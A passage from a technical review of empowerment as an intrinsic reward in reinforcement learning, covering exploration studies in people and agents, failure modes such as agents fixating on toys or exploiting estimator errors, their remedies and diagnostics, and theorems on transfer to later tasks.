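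The result for information gain has changed between versions of the paper. An early workshop version, *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?* (2023), found that information gain was related to progress in people. Lidayan, Du and colleagues published a version under the 2025 title in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026. In that version, all three quantities are related to progress in both age groups, although the relationship for information gain is weaker in children. The results for entropy and empowerment have the same direction in all three versions.

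Lidayan and colleagues also recorded what the players said to themselves. Among ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who more often stated a goal, such as getting meat, unlocked more achievements per life, with a correlation of 0.8. The number of questions they asked made no difference. The sample is small, so this is only a hint that having a goal helps, but a reward for influence doesn't supply goals.

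### What a correlation with progress can show

Progress brings influence, since a new pickaxe gives a player new options whatever the reason for making it, so a link between the two doesn't show that people explore well because they seek influence. Experience could also account for both. Among the children, 77% had played Minecraft before, as had 54% of the adults, and someone who knows that game will both collect more and try more actions that work.

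Some of the relationship is also built into the measures. The definition of a state includes the inventory, so a player who makes a new tool enters states that other players never see. The researchers sum empowerment over all states, so each new state can raise the total. If one player has visited 10 states that offer 1 bit each and another has visited 20, the second player's total is twice as high, although neither had more than 1 bit of influence at any moment. This summing also partly explains the steady rise over time.

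The study shows that players who got further had also found more ways of affecting the game. Such studies can help narrow down the candidates for a reward, because a quantity unrelated to progress would be a doubtful choice. They can't show what an agent would do if rewarded for the quantity they measure, because the agent might find ways to raise that quantity that people never use. In this study, for example, the agent rewarded for visiting varied states had lower entropy than the other two trained agents, because its reward measured variety differently from the researchers' analysis.

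#### A test on recorded agents

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) had already examined such correlations in artificial agents. They recorded 2.1 billion steps of play in three Atari games and a Minecraft task that involves chopping down trees. Some agents had learned from the score, others from curiosity or novelty, and others from a combination. The study also included an agent that acted at random and one that did nothing.

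To make the calculation manageable, they reduced every screen to 8 by 8 squares with four shades of grey. They then measured each agent's one-step effective empowerment, with the next screen as the later state. As a measure of human-like behaviour, they took the screens that both the agent and human players had seen, as a share of all the screens that either had seen. Across 26 combinations of agent and game, the correlations were:

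| Quantity | With the game's score | With similarity to human play |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the screens | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Effective empowerment | 0.41 | 0.66 |

Empowerment came last in both columns. It was also less closely related to the other two quantities than they were to each other, so Matusch and colleagues suggested combining it with one of them.

The results for individual games are less favourable than the averages. In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to hit a ball, the agent that acted at random had the highest empowerment, at 0.58 bits, compared with 0.50 for the agent trained only on the score. Almost every action moves the paddle, so an agent can get nearly the maximum empowerment by moving it unpredictably. A good player has less freedom because at any moment the paddle usually has to go to one particular place. In Montezuma's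 Revenge, the agent with the highest empowerment scored no points, and the agent with the highest score had about half as much empowerment. Seaquest, a submarine game in which most meaningful actions affect the score, was the only game where the most empowered agent learned from the score alone.

Including the agent that did nothing also raises the correlations. It had a score of zero and an empowerment of zero in every game, so any agent that moved looked better on both. In Breakout, the correlation between empowerment and score is 0.48 across all seven agents and −0.32 without the inactive one. Six agents are too few to establish that the true relationship is negative, but the 0.48 mainly reflects the difference between playing and not playing, and doesn't show that the better players had more influence.

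These results concern effective empowerment. Potential empowerment would compare the positions the agents reached, and the random agent would get no credit for merely acting randomly. The Crafter comparison used a capacity measure of this kind, which may be one reason empowerment did better there.

### Experiments on what people prefer

Researchers can learn more about people's reasons by studying individual choices or by changing the situation. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (2023), Brändle, Stocks and colleagues analysed the choices of 29,493 people who played Little Alchemy 2. Players start with four elements and combine objects to create up to 720 others. Some creations cannot be combined further, while others are ingredients for many more.

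The players preferred combinations that were likely to produce useful ingredients, a preference Brändle and colleagues call empowerment. Their measure is similar to counting reachable states, because the same combination always gives the same result, but they did not calculate a channel capacity. The preference disappeared in a version of the game whose objects had no recognisable meaning, so people evidently used what they knew about the world to guess which objects would lead to others. Someone who has never made metal in the game can still expect it to be useful for tools, whereas SEE's agent has to discover such relationships over hundreds of millions of steps.

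Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* that a preference for influence appears very early in life and helps children learn about cause and effect. In a 1970s experiment, Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a mobile to babies' feet, and babies as young as three months learned to kick to make the mobile move. In a more recent version, babies alternated between kicking and keeping still, which made the mobile move less but let them compare the effects. Other experiments found that babies smiled when their own actions caused an effect but not when it happened regardless of what they did.

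Yiu and colleagues designed their own experiments to separate influence from mere variety and mere reliability. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that changed the size of a star. Each machine had a large, a medium and a small slot:

- The first always produced the same size, whichever slot the star went into. The choice of slot therefore gave 0 bits of influence.
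- The second produced a large star from the large slot, a medium one from the medium slot and a small one from the small slot, which gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.
- The third produced a random size, so its influence was also 0 bits.

The researchers then added an extra-small slot to each machine and asked the participants to make something new, an extra-small star. Of the children, 46% used the correct machine, as did 81% of the adults. A third would have done so by guessing. The participants also applied what they had learned to hats of different sizes and light bulbs of different brightness.

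These tasks show that people recognise influence and know how to use it, but not that they value it for its own sake. Anyone who wants an extra-small star has a practical reason to choose the machine that can reliably make one. The researchers' final question, which machine participants would keep, was more relevant. For work (making new things), 49% of the children and 75% of the adults chose the controllable machine with varied results. For play, 31% of the children and 59% of the adults chose it, and more of both groups chose the random machine for play than for work. The children's choices for play were spread about evenly across the three machines.

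An intrinsic reward is closer to play, where no one has asked for a particular result. Adults still favoured influence in play, but children showed no clear preference. Yiu and colleagues suggest that children may be especially sensitive to information gain, although they note that the children's answers were also noisier in general. A machine with random results still offers something to watch, which empowerment does not measure.

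The second experiment, with 66 children and 60 adults, used two machines. On one, the slot determined the star's size and its brightness was random; on the other, the slot determined brightness and size was random. If both features count, each machine offers 1.58 bits, so a reward for influence doesn't favour either. But when the researchers asked which machine participants would keep to make things bigger, 73% of the children and 80% of the adults chose the one that controlled size. To make things brighter, 71% of the children and 88% of the adults chose the one that controlled brightness. The question determined which feature mattered, much as the choice to count only the inventory did for the agent in Crafter.

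## High scores without useful behaviour: causes, signs and remedies

The mutual information between actions and states does not depend on how valuable an outcome is. An agent with no other reward treats all the differences it can control alike, so it can score highly by doing something useless. This can happen for several reasons, and a remedy for one often does not fix another.

### An agent that never puts down its toy

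The simplest case is the ten-way switch, which earns an agent 3.32 bits of reward per step even if the switch is connected to nothing. Belikov compares this to a computer game, which gives the player many different results and immediate control over them.

Agents rewarded for prediction error have the opposite weakness. Suppose the reward is the agent's surprise, defined as −log₂ of the probability it had assigned to what it then saw. The screen with 1,024 random patterns gives 10 bits a step forever, because practice never makes the patterns predictable. The switch gives nothing once the agent knows what each press does.

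The mutual information between actions and states subtracts the uncertainty about the state that remains once the action is known. This removes the screen's 10 bits but none of the switch's 3.32 bits. Rewarding information gain may not help either. Belikov points out that if the result of a die throw counts as something to learn about the world, every throw yields log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits.

You can detect this failure by recording where the agent spends its time. The agent spends most of its steps on one object and reaches hardly any new states, although its reward stays high.

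Belikov doubts that a better reward can solve the problem, and proposes changing the environment instead. Every action would use energy, and an agent low on energy would move unreliably until it found food. For example, if low energy made half of all presses select a random setting, the switch would give only 0.90 bits, so the agent would have a reason to leave it and eat.

He has designed a predator–prey world to test this but has not yet reported results. One planned comparison removes the effect of energy on movement, because an agent might chase prey simply for the influence it has over them. There is already some reason for caution, because Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' greedy agent also needed food and only moved back and forth between the food and its favourite spot. The need for food can interrupt a behaviour without making it any less rewarding when the agent returns to it.

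The reward can also account for energy use. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) defines empowerment per joule as the mutual information divided by the expected energy the actions use. It also defines a curve that gives the largest mutual information for each energy budget.

Suppose leaving the switch alone uses no energy and moving it to any other setting uses one joule. With an average limit of half a joule per step, the agent can get 2.58 bits, or 5.2 bits per joule. With a limit of a tenth of a joule, it gets only 0.79 bits, but 7.9 bits per joule. An agent that maximised bits per joule would rarely move the switch or do anything else that uses energy. Takahashi and Hayashi recommend the curve as the main measure, partly because the ratio is so sensitive to actions that use almost no energy.

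### Random symbols in a notebook

Belikov also describes a robot that can write one of two symbols in a notebook at each step. In k steps it can produce 2ᵏ different texts, so its influence over the notebook is log₂ 2ᵏ = k bits. To get all k bits, the robot must write at random, making every text equally likely. A robot that wrote only sensible sentences would score lower, because they are a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

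The notebook is a worse problem than the switch when the agent looks far ahead. After 1,000 steps, the switch still shows only its last setting, which is worth 3.32 bits. Even in a room so large that the robot never reaches a wall, its final position is worth at most 19.9 bits. The notebook is worth 1,000 bits because it keeps every symbol.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives a general upper limit of T log₂ |A| bits on the influence that an agent choosing among |A| actions can have over T steps. The limit holds even if the agent reacts to what it sees and every state along the way counts. If the robot can only write one of its two symbols, random writing reaches this limit, so no other behaviour can earn more. If it can write any of 26 letters or move in four directions, random writing earns 4.70 bits a step,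 and the limit is 4.91.

Leaving the notebook out of the counted variables removes the incentive to write in it just to raise the score. If the notebook was the problem, the estimated influence will then fall sharply. However, the agent would also lose any reward for learning to keep useful notes.

Belikov suggests a different remedy for a similar agent that can change the pixels of an image. If rewarded only for influence, the agent might produce pictures that look like noise. He would add a reward for the mutual information between different parts of the picture. This is zero for a blank picture, where nothing varies, and for random noise, where one part doesn't help predict another. It is positive when pictures vary but each has some regularity. The agent could still draw the same checkerboard every time, so he adds a reward for variety between pictures and a penalty for pointless changes.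 Even then, he notes, barcodes and repeated textures may score well, and the designer has four terms to balance.

### A thousand postures

Suppose a robot arm has three joints, and each can stop at ten angles a tenth of a degree apart. No joint moves by even one degree, but the arm has 1,000 distinguishable postures, so its influence is log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. A forklift that can deliver a crate to any of 1,000 shelves has the same influence.

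Skill learning is particularly prone to this failure. In Belikov's example, an agent starts at the centre of a disc and gives each skill its own thin slice. The skills are perfectly recognisable even if the agent hardly leaves the centre. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove that any number of distinguishable skills can fit into an arbitrarily small region of a continuous world. Influence can therefore grow without limit while all the skills earn almost the same reward on any task whose reward changes smoothly with position.

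SEE failed on the ant when Ji and colleagues trained the classifier only on skills from their true starting states. They say it failed because the classifier and the skills came to rely on tiny differences between states. The estimate of influence rose during training, although the potential policy hardly moved the ant. The sign of this problem is a rising estimate without a matching increase in how far the agent, or anything it handles, moves.

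One remedy is to add random noise to the states while training the classifier. Ji and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the ant tasks and 0.01 for the blocks, but still gave the policy the exact states. Crafter needed no noise because its inventory is counted in whole items.

If blurring adds a random error of about one degree to each of the robot arm's angle readings, the 1,000 tiny postures yield at most 0.17 bits in total. Spacing the angles ten degrees apart recovers almost all of the 9.97 bits, so the reward favours larger movements.

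Ji and colleagues kept the noise and the rest of the training the same in the version that failed, so noise alone was not enough for the ant. Noise also does not stop an agent from waving its arms in wide, easily recognised patterns, and it can hide small differences that matter, such as whether a thread has gone through the eye of a needle. Distance-based objectives such as METRA, which reward skills for going further, also make small, precise movements harder to learn.

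### Values that grow without limit

As with the pendulum, influence over a continuous world can be infinite if there is no noise. Belikov illustrates this with a world where the next state is the action plus some noise. If both have Gaussian distributions, the mutual information is

I(A;S'|s) = ½ log₂(1 + σ²/N),

where σ² is the variance of the action and N is the variance of the noise. The value also grows without limit as the agent uses larger actions. When the noise is already small, making the actions ten times larger adds about 3.32 bits, the same as acquiring a ten-way switch. An agent with this reward will therefore learn to push as hard as it can.

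Actions that are always near their limits are a warning sign. We can also repeat the calculation with a finer measurement. Suppose a motor can put a carriage anywhere on a one-metre rail. If we measure its position to the nearest centimetre, there are 100 possible results and the influence is 6.64 bits. Measuring to the nearest millimetre raises it to 9.97 bits, although the motor is the same.

The remedy is to limit the actions and fix either the noise or the resolution. Takahashi and Hayashi require researchers to state this choice and to use the same one for every system they compare. Even then, the figures are useful only for comparisons.

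### Rewards for the estimator's mistakes

In most of these cases, the agent really does have the influence it is credited with, but an agent can also earn a high reward because the estimate is wrong. Suppose 100 places each offer 2 bits, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. On average, the highest estimate will be about 3.25 bits, and an agent that follows it will go to the place whose value is most overestimated. Reinforcement learning repeats this search throughout training, so even rare errors can have a large effect on behaviour.

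A variational lower bound offers limited protection against overestimating mutual information, because it holds only on average and the networks that predict future rewards can be wrong in either direction. When Ji and colleagues tested Mohamed and Rezende's method on the ant and the blocks, its estimates were very large at the start of training and remained unstable. The faulty estimates led to poor behaviour, which produced poor data for the next round of training.

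As precautions in their own method, Ji and colleagues used a classifier too simple to pick up every small difference and trained it only on recent episodes, since older ones came from skills that had since changed. The second precaution left the classifier with less data to learn from. The skill policies also learned from older episodes, which the researchers relabelled with whichever skill fitted best. This reduced the amount of data needed, but it introduced a bias and made some of the skills collapse into one another.

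Rescaling can hide the problem. Belikov warns that if novelty rewards are adjusted to the average and spread of each batch, the adjustment magnifies the small differences that remain as episodes become more alike, so the rewards look as good as before. The same could happen with a rescaled reward for influence.

One can check for such errors by training a new decoder from scratch and testing it on transitions that neither decoder has seen. If the agent has real influence, the two decoders should give similar estimates. Tsiokos also uses null cases, where the agent should have no influence, to confirm that a reading is not an artefact.

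### Staying too long and avoiding rough ground

An agent that seeks potential empowerment may find a good place and never look for a better one. Suppose it is at the ten-way switch, a 16-way switch worth 4 bits a step is some distance away, and the cells in between are worth 2 bits each. A greedy agent won't leave, because every neighbouring cell is worse. An agent that adds up future rewards with a discount factor of 0.99 will leave only if the better switch is at most 41 steps away.

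If the ground between the switches is so rough that the agent has no control there, it earns nothing on the way, and the limit falls to 18 steps. This is a sensible response to the reward, but it keeps the agent away from places it would prefer once there. Using fixed action sequences to measure influence makes the problem worse, as it did on the Windy Bridge.

One can detect this failure by starting the agent on the far side. If it stays there, and its estimated influence is higher there than where it usually settles, the crossing had kept it away. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 would extend the two limits to 413 and 185 steps, but it would also make the rewards harder to learn. Garg and colleagues' bonus for the best point on a path removes the penalty for moving on, but they designed it to help an agent that also has a task.

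### Penalising side effects

The remaining two remedies give the agent more information about which differences matter. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, assign each skill one or more target variables, such as whether the agent has picked up a certain tool. They define the skill's side effects as the expected number of other variables that differ between its start and its end. The reward is

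r = Σ rᵢ − ℓ.

The sum runs over the target variables, and rᵢ is an ordinary skill-learning reward calculated from variable i alone. The penalty ℓ is zero if the other variables end as they began and positive otherwise.

An earlier method, DUSDi, by Hu and colleagues (2024), instead minimises the mutual information between a skill and the variables it should leave alone. Colaço Carr and colleagues show how this can fail, using the example of a robot arm near a cup of coffee. If every skill knocks the cup over, the cup's final state does not depend on which skill the robot used, so the mutual information is 0 and DUSDi does not penalise the spill.

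They added their penalty to three existing methods, DIAYN, variational intrinsic control and LSD, with 16 skills each, and tested them in three small grid worlds. In the first, four tools lay in four rooms. The researchers ran the skills one after another in every possible order and measured what fraction of all states the agent could end up in. They summarised the results for sequences of different lengths in a single score:

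| Method | Original skills | Focused skills | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational intrinsic control | 0.35 | 1.86 | 5.3 times |
| DIAYN | 0.62 | 1.69 | 2.7 times |
| LSD | 0.61 | 1.84 | 3.0 times |

Most of this improvement probably comes from the choice of targets, not from the penalty. The researchers had assigned two skills to each tool, so the focused agents' training already singled out the tools as important. DUSDi, which had the same assignments, covered about as many states.

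The other two worlds are a better test of the penalty. In ForageWorld, the agent had to collect resources without trampling three plants. In MudWorld, it had to fetch a treasure from a patch of mud and leave fewer than five muddy cells behind. Focused skills did much better than DUSDi's in ForageWorld. In MudWorld, only focused skills succeeded, and they failed without the penalty.

Colaço Carr and colleagues then trained agents on a task reward that left out the plants and the spreading mud. Agents with focused skills still avoided most of the damage, while the others earned the incomplete reward in ways that harmed the real task. Focused skills are useful here because designers often forget to mention things they want left alone.

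The method needs a state already divided into meaningful variables, and a camera image isn't divided that way. The penalty also applies to every change, harmful or not. For example, in one skill the agent learned to fetch a tool and return to its starting point, because the agent's position was not one of the skill's targets. Colaço Carr and colleagues expect the method to work in larger worlds but have not tested it there.

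### Asking people which differences matter

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, have a person watch short clips of the agent and either mark each one as irrelevant or name the kind of behaviour it shows, such as running or jumping. A network learns to predict these labels. Each skill is assigned one of the relevant kinds and earns an extra reward when the network recognises that kind in the skill's behaviour. The agent is also rewarded for exploring and for making its skills distinguishable. The weight of the extra reward grows as the labels accumulate.

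The main experiments used four simulated bodies and 1,400 labels from a simulated person. The agents then practised specific tasks briefly. On a randomly chosen task, the researchers' method was more likely than not to beat each alternative, including three that learn skills without human feedback. Without practice, its advantage over HaSD, an earlier method based on human preferences, was less clear. Even with only 40 labels, its skills without practice did better than those of ComSD, one of the three methods without feedback.

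However, the simulated person used the rewards of the test tasks to decide which behaviours were relevant. This gave the agent information about the test in advance, so its advantage over methods without that information is unsurprising. HaSD is a fairer comparison because it also received feedback.

The researchers also tested the two kinds of feedback in a circular room, where the relevant behaviours were trips to different sectors, from 2 to 16 of them. HaSD, which asks people which of two behaviours they prefer, missed sectors once there were four or more. Labels still worked because each label identifies the sector, whereas a preference only ranks two clips.

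Most of what the agents did was irrelevant. When the researchers chose clips at random, only 15% of those from the four-legged robot and 2% of those from the hopper received a relevant label. They therefore used the network's predictions to pick clips likely to be relevant, which raised the share above half for each body.

In a small trial, Hussonnois and colleagues did the labelling themselves, giving 400 labels in about 20 minutes for the circular room with four sectors. They disagreed with the simulated person 30% of the time, but the resulting skills looked similar. Labelling was quick for these simple paths on a map, but the trial didn't test how well people unfamiliar with the project would label more complicated behaviour. The researchers also acknowledge that their agent learns only skills that people find meaningful, so it would be unlikely to discover a useful one that nobody recognised.

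### The designer's preferences

Each of these remedies depends on the designer's judgement, although rewarding influence was supposed to spare the designer from specifying what the agent should do. The designer has to decide how much noise to add, where to put the food, which variables to count or protect, and what makes a behaviour relevant.

An agent can score highly on empowerment without doing anything useful, and a better estimator won't fix this. Ji and colleagues explain that without outside information, empowerment can distinguish between outcomes only by how controllable they are. They prove that an agent can have arbitrarily large influence and still gain almost nothing from it if its later rewards depend on something else. Information about which outcomes matter therefore has to come from outside the measure. The original definition of empowerment also relied on such information,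 because someone had to choose the agent's sensor.

The remedies differ greatly in how much guidance the designer has to provide. Fixing the resolution of a sensor provides very little guidance about what the agent should do. Counting only the inventory in Crafter provides more but still leaves the agent plenty to discover. Labelling clips as "running forward" comes close to setting the task, and a designer with only a few tasks in mind may find it easier to reward them directly. A remedy is worthwhile if a little guidance leads to a wide range of useful behaviour that the designer did not have to describe.

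### What to measure besides influence

The number of bits alone can't show whether any of these failures has occurred. Takahashi and Hayashi provide a list of conventions to report with any figure for empowerment per joule, including the horizon, the noise and the method of estimation. Belikov would also record the time spent on toys and the area covered. Ji and colleagues judged behaviour by quantities that were not part of the reward, such as the ant's distance from the ball. The following checklist combines these suggestions with the tests described above:

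| Measurement to report | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Counted variables, horizon, noise and resolution | Whether two figures are comparable |
| Influence recalculated at a finer resolution | Bits that come from precise measurement |
| Influence recalculated without each variable in turn | A notebook or toy that supplies most of the score |
| A new decoder's estimate on unseen transitions | A policy that exploits the first decoder's errors |
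| The estimate when actions have no effect, and the estimator's ceiling | False influence, or differences too large to register |
| Share of time spent with each object | An agent that stays with one toy |
| Distance moved by the agent and by objects | Skills that differ only in tiny movements |
| Number of different states reached, on a fixed scale | Exploration that has stopped |
| Size of actions and energy used, compared with doing nothing | Influence gained by pushing harder |
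| Changes to variables that a skill was not meant to affect | Side effects |
| Results from several starting points, including hard-to-reach ones | Good places that the agent avoids travelling to |
| At least one measure of usefulness that is not part of the reward, for every training run | High influence without useful behaviour |

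## Whether influence prepares an agent for later tasks

We can test whether influence is useful by giving an agent a task it knew nothing about during training. The agent might pick the best of the skills it has already learned or keep training. Researchers have proved theorems about both approaches and compared influence with other forms of pretraining.

### Tasks for which the agent has no skill

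Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, studied worlds with a finite number of states. They describe each policy by its state occupancy, ρ(s), the discounted share of time it spends in each state. If the reward depends only on the state, the policy's average reward is

Σ ρ(s) r(s).

This sum is linear in ρ, and the occupancies an agent can achieve form a shape with flat sides and corners. Every reward therefore has a best policy at one of the corners, and every corner is best for some reward. An agent with a skill at each corner would already have a best policy for any task.

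Skills that maximise the mutual information I(Z;S) between skill codes and states all lie at corners of the set of state distributions that policies can produce, so each is the best policy for some reward. But the agent normally learns at most |S| different skills, where |S| is the number of states, and adding more skill codes only produces duplicates. There can be up to |A|^|S| corners, where |A| is the number of actions. On a five-by-five grid with five actions, the agent would normally learn at most 25 skills, while there could be up to about 300 quadrillion corners.

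Suppose a machine has three buttons, each of which lights one of three lamps with these probabilities:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button 1 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Button 2 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Button 3 | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The agent has the most influence, 0.9 bits, when it chooses evenly between buttons 1 and 2. It never presses button 3, because its results are too similar to a mixture of the other two buttons' results. If a later task rewards only the blue lamp, button 3 is the best choice, but the agent has no skill for pressing it.

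### A starting point for further learning

The result is more favourable for an agent that continues to learn. Eysenbach and his co-authors imagine an opponent who sees the agent's starting occupancy ρ and then chooses the reward. The agent changes its occupancy to ρ*, at a total cost of

regret + D_KL(ρ* ‖ ρ).

Regret is the reward the agent misses compared with the best policy, and the KL divergence measures how much the agent had to change. The starting point with the lowest worst-case combination of the two is provably the average occupancy of the skills that maximise mutual information. An agent can produce this occupancy by following one of those skills, chosen at random.

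In the example, choosing evenly between buttons 1 and 2 lights red 45% of the time, green 45% and blue 10%. Buttons 1 and 2 are each 0.9 bits away from this average, but button 3 is only 0.06 bits away, so the agent can switch to button 3 with little change in the distribution of lamps, even though it had neglected that button. If the agent had started by always pressing button 1, it would never have seen the green lamp, and the divergence of button 2 from its average would be infinite.

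The theorem assumes that the agent can change its state occupancy directly and exactly. A real agent changes the weights of a network, and has to explore to learn how each change affects which states it visits. Eysenbach and colleagues call the assumption somewhat unrealistic. The theorem gives a reason to expect that pretraining could help, but it doesn't predict how many training steps a real agent would save.

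### Empowerment as a radius

This analysis covers the skills available from a given start. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues use the same geometry to compare starting states. If P(s₀) is the set of all state occupancies the agent can achieve from s₀, then

E_pot(s₀) = min_q max_p D_KL(p ‖ q), with p in P(s₀).

Here q is the distribution over states that minimises the distance to the furthest achievable occupancy. It acts as the centre of the set of achievable occupancies, and potential empowerment is the radius. The best skills all lie at this distance from the centre.

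For a single move from an open cell on the square grid, q gives each of the four neighbouring cells a probability of ¼. Each move leads to one of them with certainty, so its outcome distribution is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, from q. A corner has only three outcomes, so the radius there is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

Ji and colleagues conclude that empowered states are central. However, the centre in the theorem is the distribution q, not the starting state, and the radius measures how much the agent's possible futures differ. In an empty room, the state with the most varied futures is also in the middle, but this need not be true elsewhere.

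They illustrate this with a five-by-five grid containing a hallway and a key. The agent starts at the bottom of the hallway, the key is at the top, and the agent needs the key to enter parts of the grid. An agent that followed potential empowerment walked up the hallway, took the key and returned to the middle of the grid. It had already passed through the middle on its way up, but being there with the key is a different state, from which it can reach more places.

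The researchers couldn't list every corner of P(s₀), even for this small grid, so they drew 1,000 random rewards for each starting state, found the best occupancy for each reward and ran the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on those occupancies. This gives a lower bound on the true empowerment.

### Why doorways score highly

Ji and colleagues also express empowerment in terms of time. Suppose the agent repeatedly starts at s₀ and runs a skill until it stops. Let H be the number of attempts it needs before one of them ends in a particular state s₊. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected number is 1/p. Empowerment is then the largest possible average of

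log E[H] − log E[H|z].

The first term is for an agent that picks a new random skill on each attempt, and the second is for one that uses skill z every time.

Suppose an agent in a doorway has one skill for each of two rooms. The first skill ends at a certain chair in 10% of attempts, and the second never does. To reach the chair, the agent needs 20 attempts on average if it chooses between the skills at random and 10 if it always uses the first. This halving corresponds to 1 bit.

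This formula is an exact restatement of mutual information, so it doesn't prove that doorways have high empowerment. The evidence for that comes from two eight-by-eight grids, each divided by a wall with a doorway. When the doorway was in the middle of the wall, it had the highest empowerment even with γ at 0.5, where a skill lasts only a step or two. When the doorway was in a corner, the middle of each room scored highest at first. The doorway scored highest once the researchers raised γ to 0.95, because the agent then looked far enough ahead for the other room to matter.

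### How much reward a bit guarantees

To connect influence with later tasks, Ji and colleagues let the agent learn its skills first. They then draw a random reward for every state and let the agent use whichever skill earns the most. Averaged over many such draws, the agent's reward is

J(s₀) = E_r[max_z E[r(S₊)|s₀,z]].

The random rewards average zero, so an agent with only one skill has a J of 0. J therefore measures the benefit of having a choice. They prove that

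J(s₀) ≥ I(Z;S₊|s₀) / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8.

The information here is in nats, so each bit guarantees at least 0.34 units of reward.

The proof assumes that each state's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, so the rewards favour no state. In the standard case, the variance equals the number of states, so splitting a state into two identical ones leaves J unchanged.

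The guarantee is fairly loose. If the agent can reach any of four outcomes with certainty, the guaranteed reward is about a third of what the agent earns, and with 100 outcomes it is about a tenth.

#### Two sharp outcomes or three blurred ones

Because the theorem gives only a minimum, a state with more influence can still be worse preparation. Ji and colleagues compare two starting states. From one, the agent can choose between two outcomes with certainty. From the other, it can aim for any of three, but it sometimes gets one of the others. Their probabilities give these values:

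| | Two sharp outcomes | Three blurred outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the intended outcome | 100% | 77% |
| Chance of each other outcome | 0% | 12% |
| Influence | 1 bit | 0.57 bits |
| Guaranteed J | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Actual J | 0.80 | 0.95 |

An agent that maximises empowerment would choose the first state, but the second gives more reward on average. The best of three random rewards is usually higher than the best of two, and this gain outweighs the loss from sometimes failing to reach it.

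The difference depends partly on how the rewards are scaled, because their variance is 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. With a variance of 1 in both, J would be 0.56 and 0.55, so the first state would be slightly better. But if the three skills are a little more accurate, each hitting its target 80% of the time, the second state is better even with a variance of 1. Its J is then 0.59, although it still has only 0.66 bits of influence.

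#### Influence without reward

The guarantee doesn't carry over to continuous worlds with smooth rewards, because many distinguishable skills can lead to points within a tiny region, like the robot arm's thousand postures. If K skills lead to K different points within a distance ε of a common centre, their mutual information is γ log K. But if the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, their average rewards differ by at most 2γε, however large K is. For example, suppose γ is 0.99 and the reward changes by at most one unit per metre. A million skills that lead to different points within a millimetre of the centre then have 19.7 bits of mutual information, but choosing the best skill instead of the worst raises the average reward by at most 0.002 units.

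The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that rewards are independent, so two neighbouring states can have completely different rewards. In most physical tasks, neighbouring states have similar rewards. For example, a robot placing a cup on a table does about equally well if the cup lands a millimetre to the left.

Rewards may also depend on something the agent doesn't control. Suppose all the settings of the ten-way switch give the same reward, and only the size of that reward is uncertain. The agent has 3.32 bits of influence in a single step, but its choice of setting makes no difference to its reward. Ji and colleagues show that the guarantee shrinks as the variance of the rewards decreases in the direction where they vary least. In this example that variance is zero, so the guarantee is zero.

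### Pretraining on empowerment

These theorems don't cover how quickly an ordinary learning algorithm adapts. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Moritz Schneider and colleagues tested this on a grid. They calculated the potential empowerment of every cell, trained agents with that value as the reward, and then trained the same policies further to reach particular goals.

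Because a long horizon can give every cell the same score, they combined several horizons in a measure called discounted empowerment:

E_λ(s) = Σ λᵏ E_{k+1}(s),

where E_{k+1} is the empowerment for k+1 steps. With λ at 0.95, one-step empowerment has full weight and 32-step empowerment about a fifth. Agents pretrained on this measure did better than agents pretrained on any single horizon the researchers tried. The results depended strongly on the choice of a single horizon but hardly at all on λ.

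The benefit of pretraining depended on the learning algorithm:

| Algorithm | Effect of pretraining |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE, a simple method that learns from whole episodes | Clearly faster learning |
| Actor-critic, which also learns to predict future reward | Faster learning, but a smaller gain |
| PPO, a more stable actor-critic method | No clear gain |
| DQN, which learns the value of each action | Faster learning and a better final result |

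The researchers suggest that pretraining makes learning less erratic, which would help the simpler algorithms most. The comparison is imperfect because PPO and DQN learned from images and faced randomly changing goals, while the other agents received their position directly and trained on one goal at a time.

In another experiment, Schneider and colleagues used REINFORCE to compare two kinds of pretrained policy. The first maximised effective empowerment in each state by copying the action probabilities from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The second travelled to states with high potential empowerment. Both learned new goals faster than an untrained policy, and the second was faster than the first. The theorem about average occupancy seems to favour the first policy, but they note that the theorem concerns skills and may not apply to single actions.

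Pretraining had two advantages in these comparisons. Counting pretraining, the simpler agents trained for twice as many steps as agents that started from scratch. The empowerment values also came from a complete map of the grid, which is enough to calculate the shortest route to each goal. The researchers didn't try pretraining agents to reach an arbitrary cell, so some of the gain may come from learning to move around at all. The comparisons between different kinds of empowerment are fairer, because those agents had the same map.

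### Using empowerment to choose actions

In pretraining, an agent learns to seek influence before it learns the task. It can also pursue both at once, usually by adding empowerment to the task reward as a bonus. Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, points out two drawbacks of adding this bonus. Changing its weight doesn't change the agent's behaviour until the agent relearns its value estimates. The bonus may also lead the agent to a policy that isn't the best one for the task.

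Kobayashi's agent learns its policy from the task alone, and empowerment comes in only when it acts. At each step, the agent draws N candidate actions from its policy. Learned models score each candidate by how far its predicted outcome differs from what one would expect without knowing the action. The agent then favours candidates with high scores. In the basic version of the method, the probability of choosing action i is

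P_i = exp(βJ_i) / Σ exp(βJ_j),

where J_i is the score and β controls how strongly the agent favours high scores.

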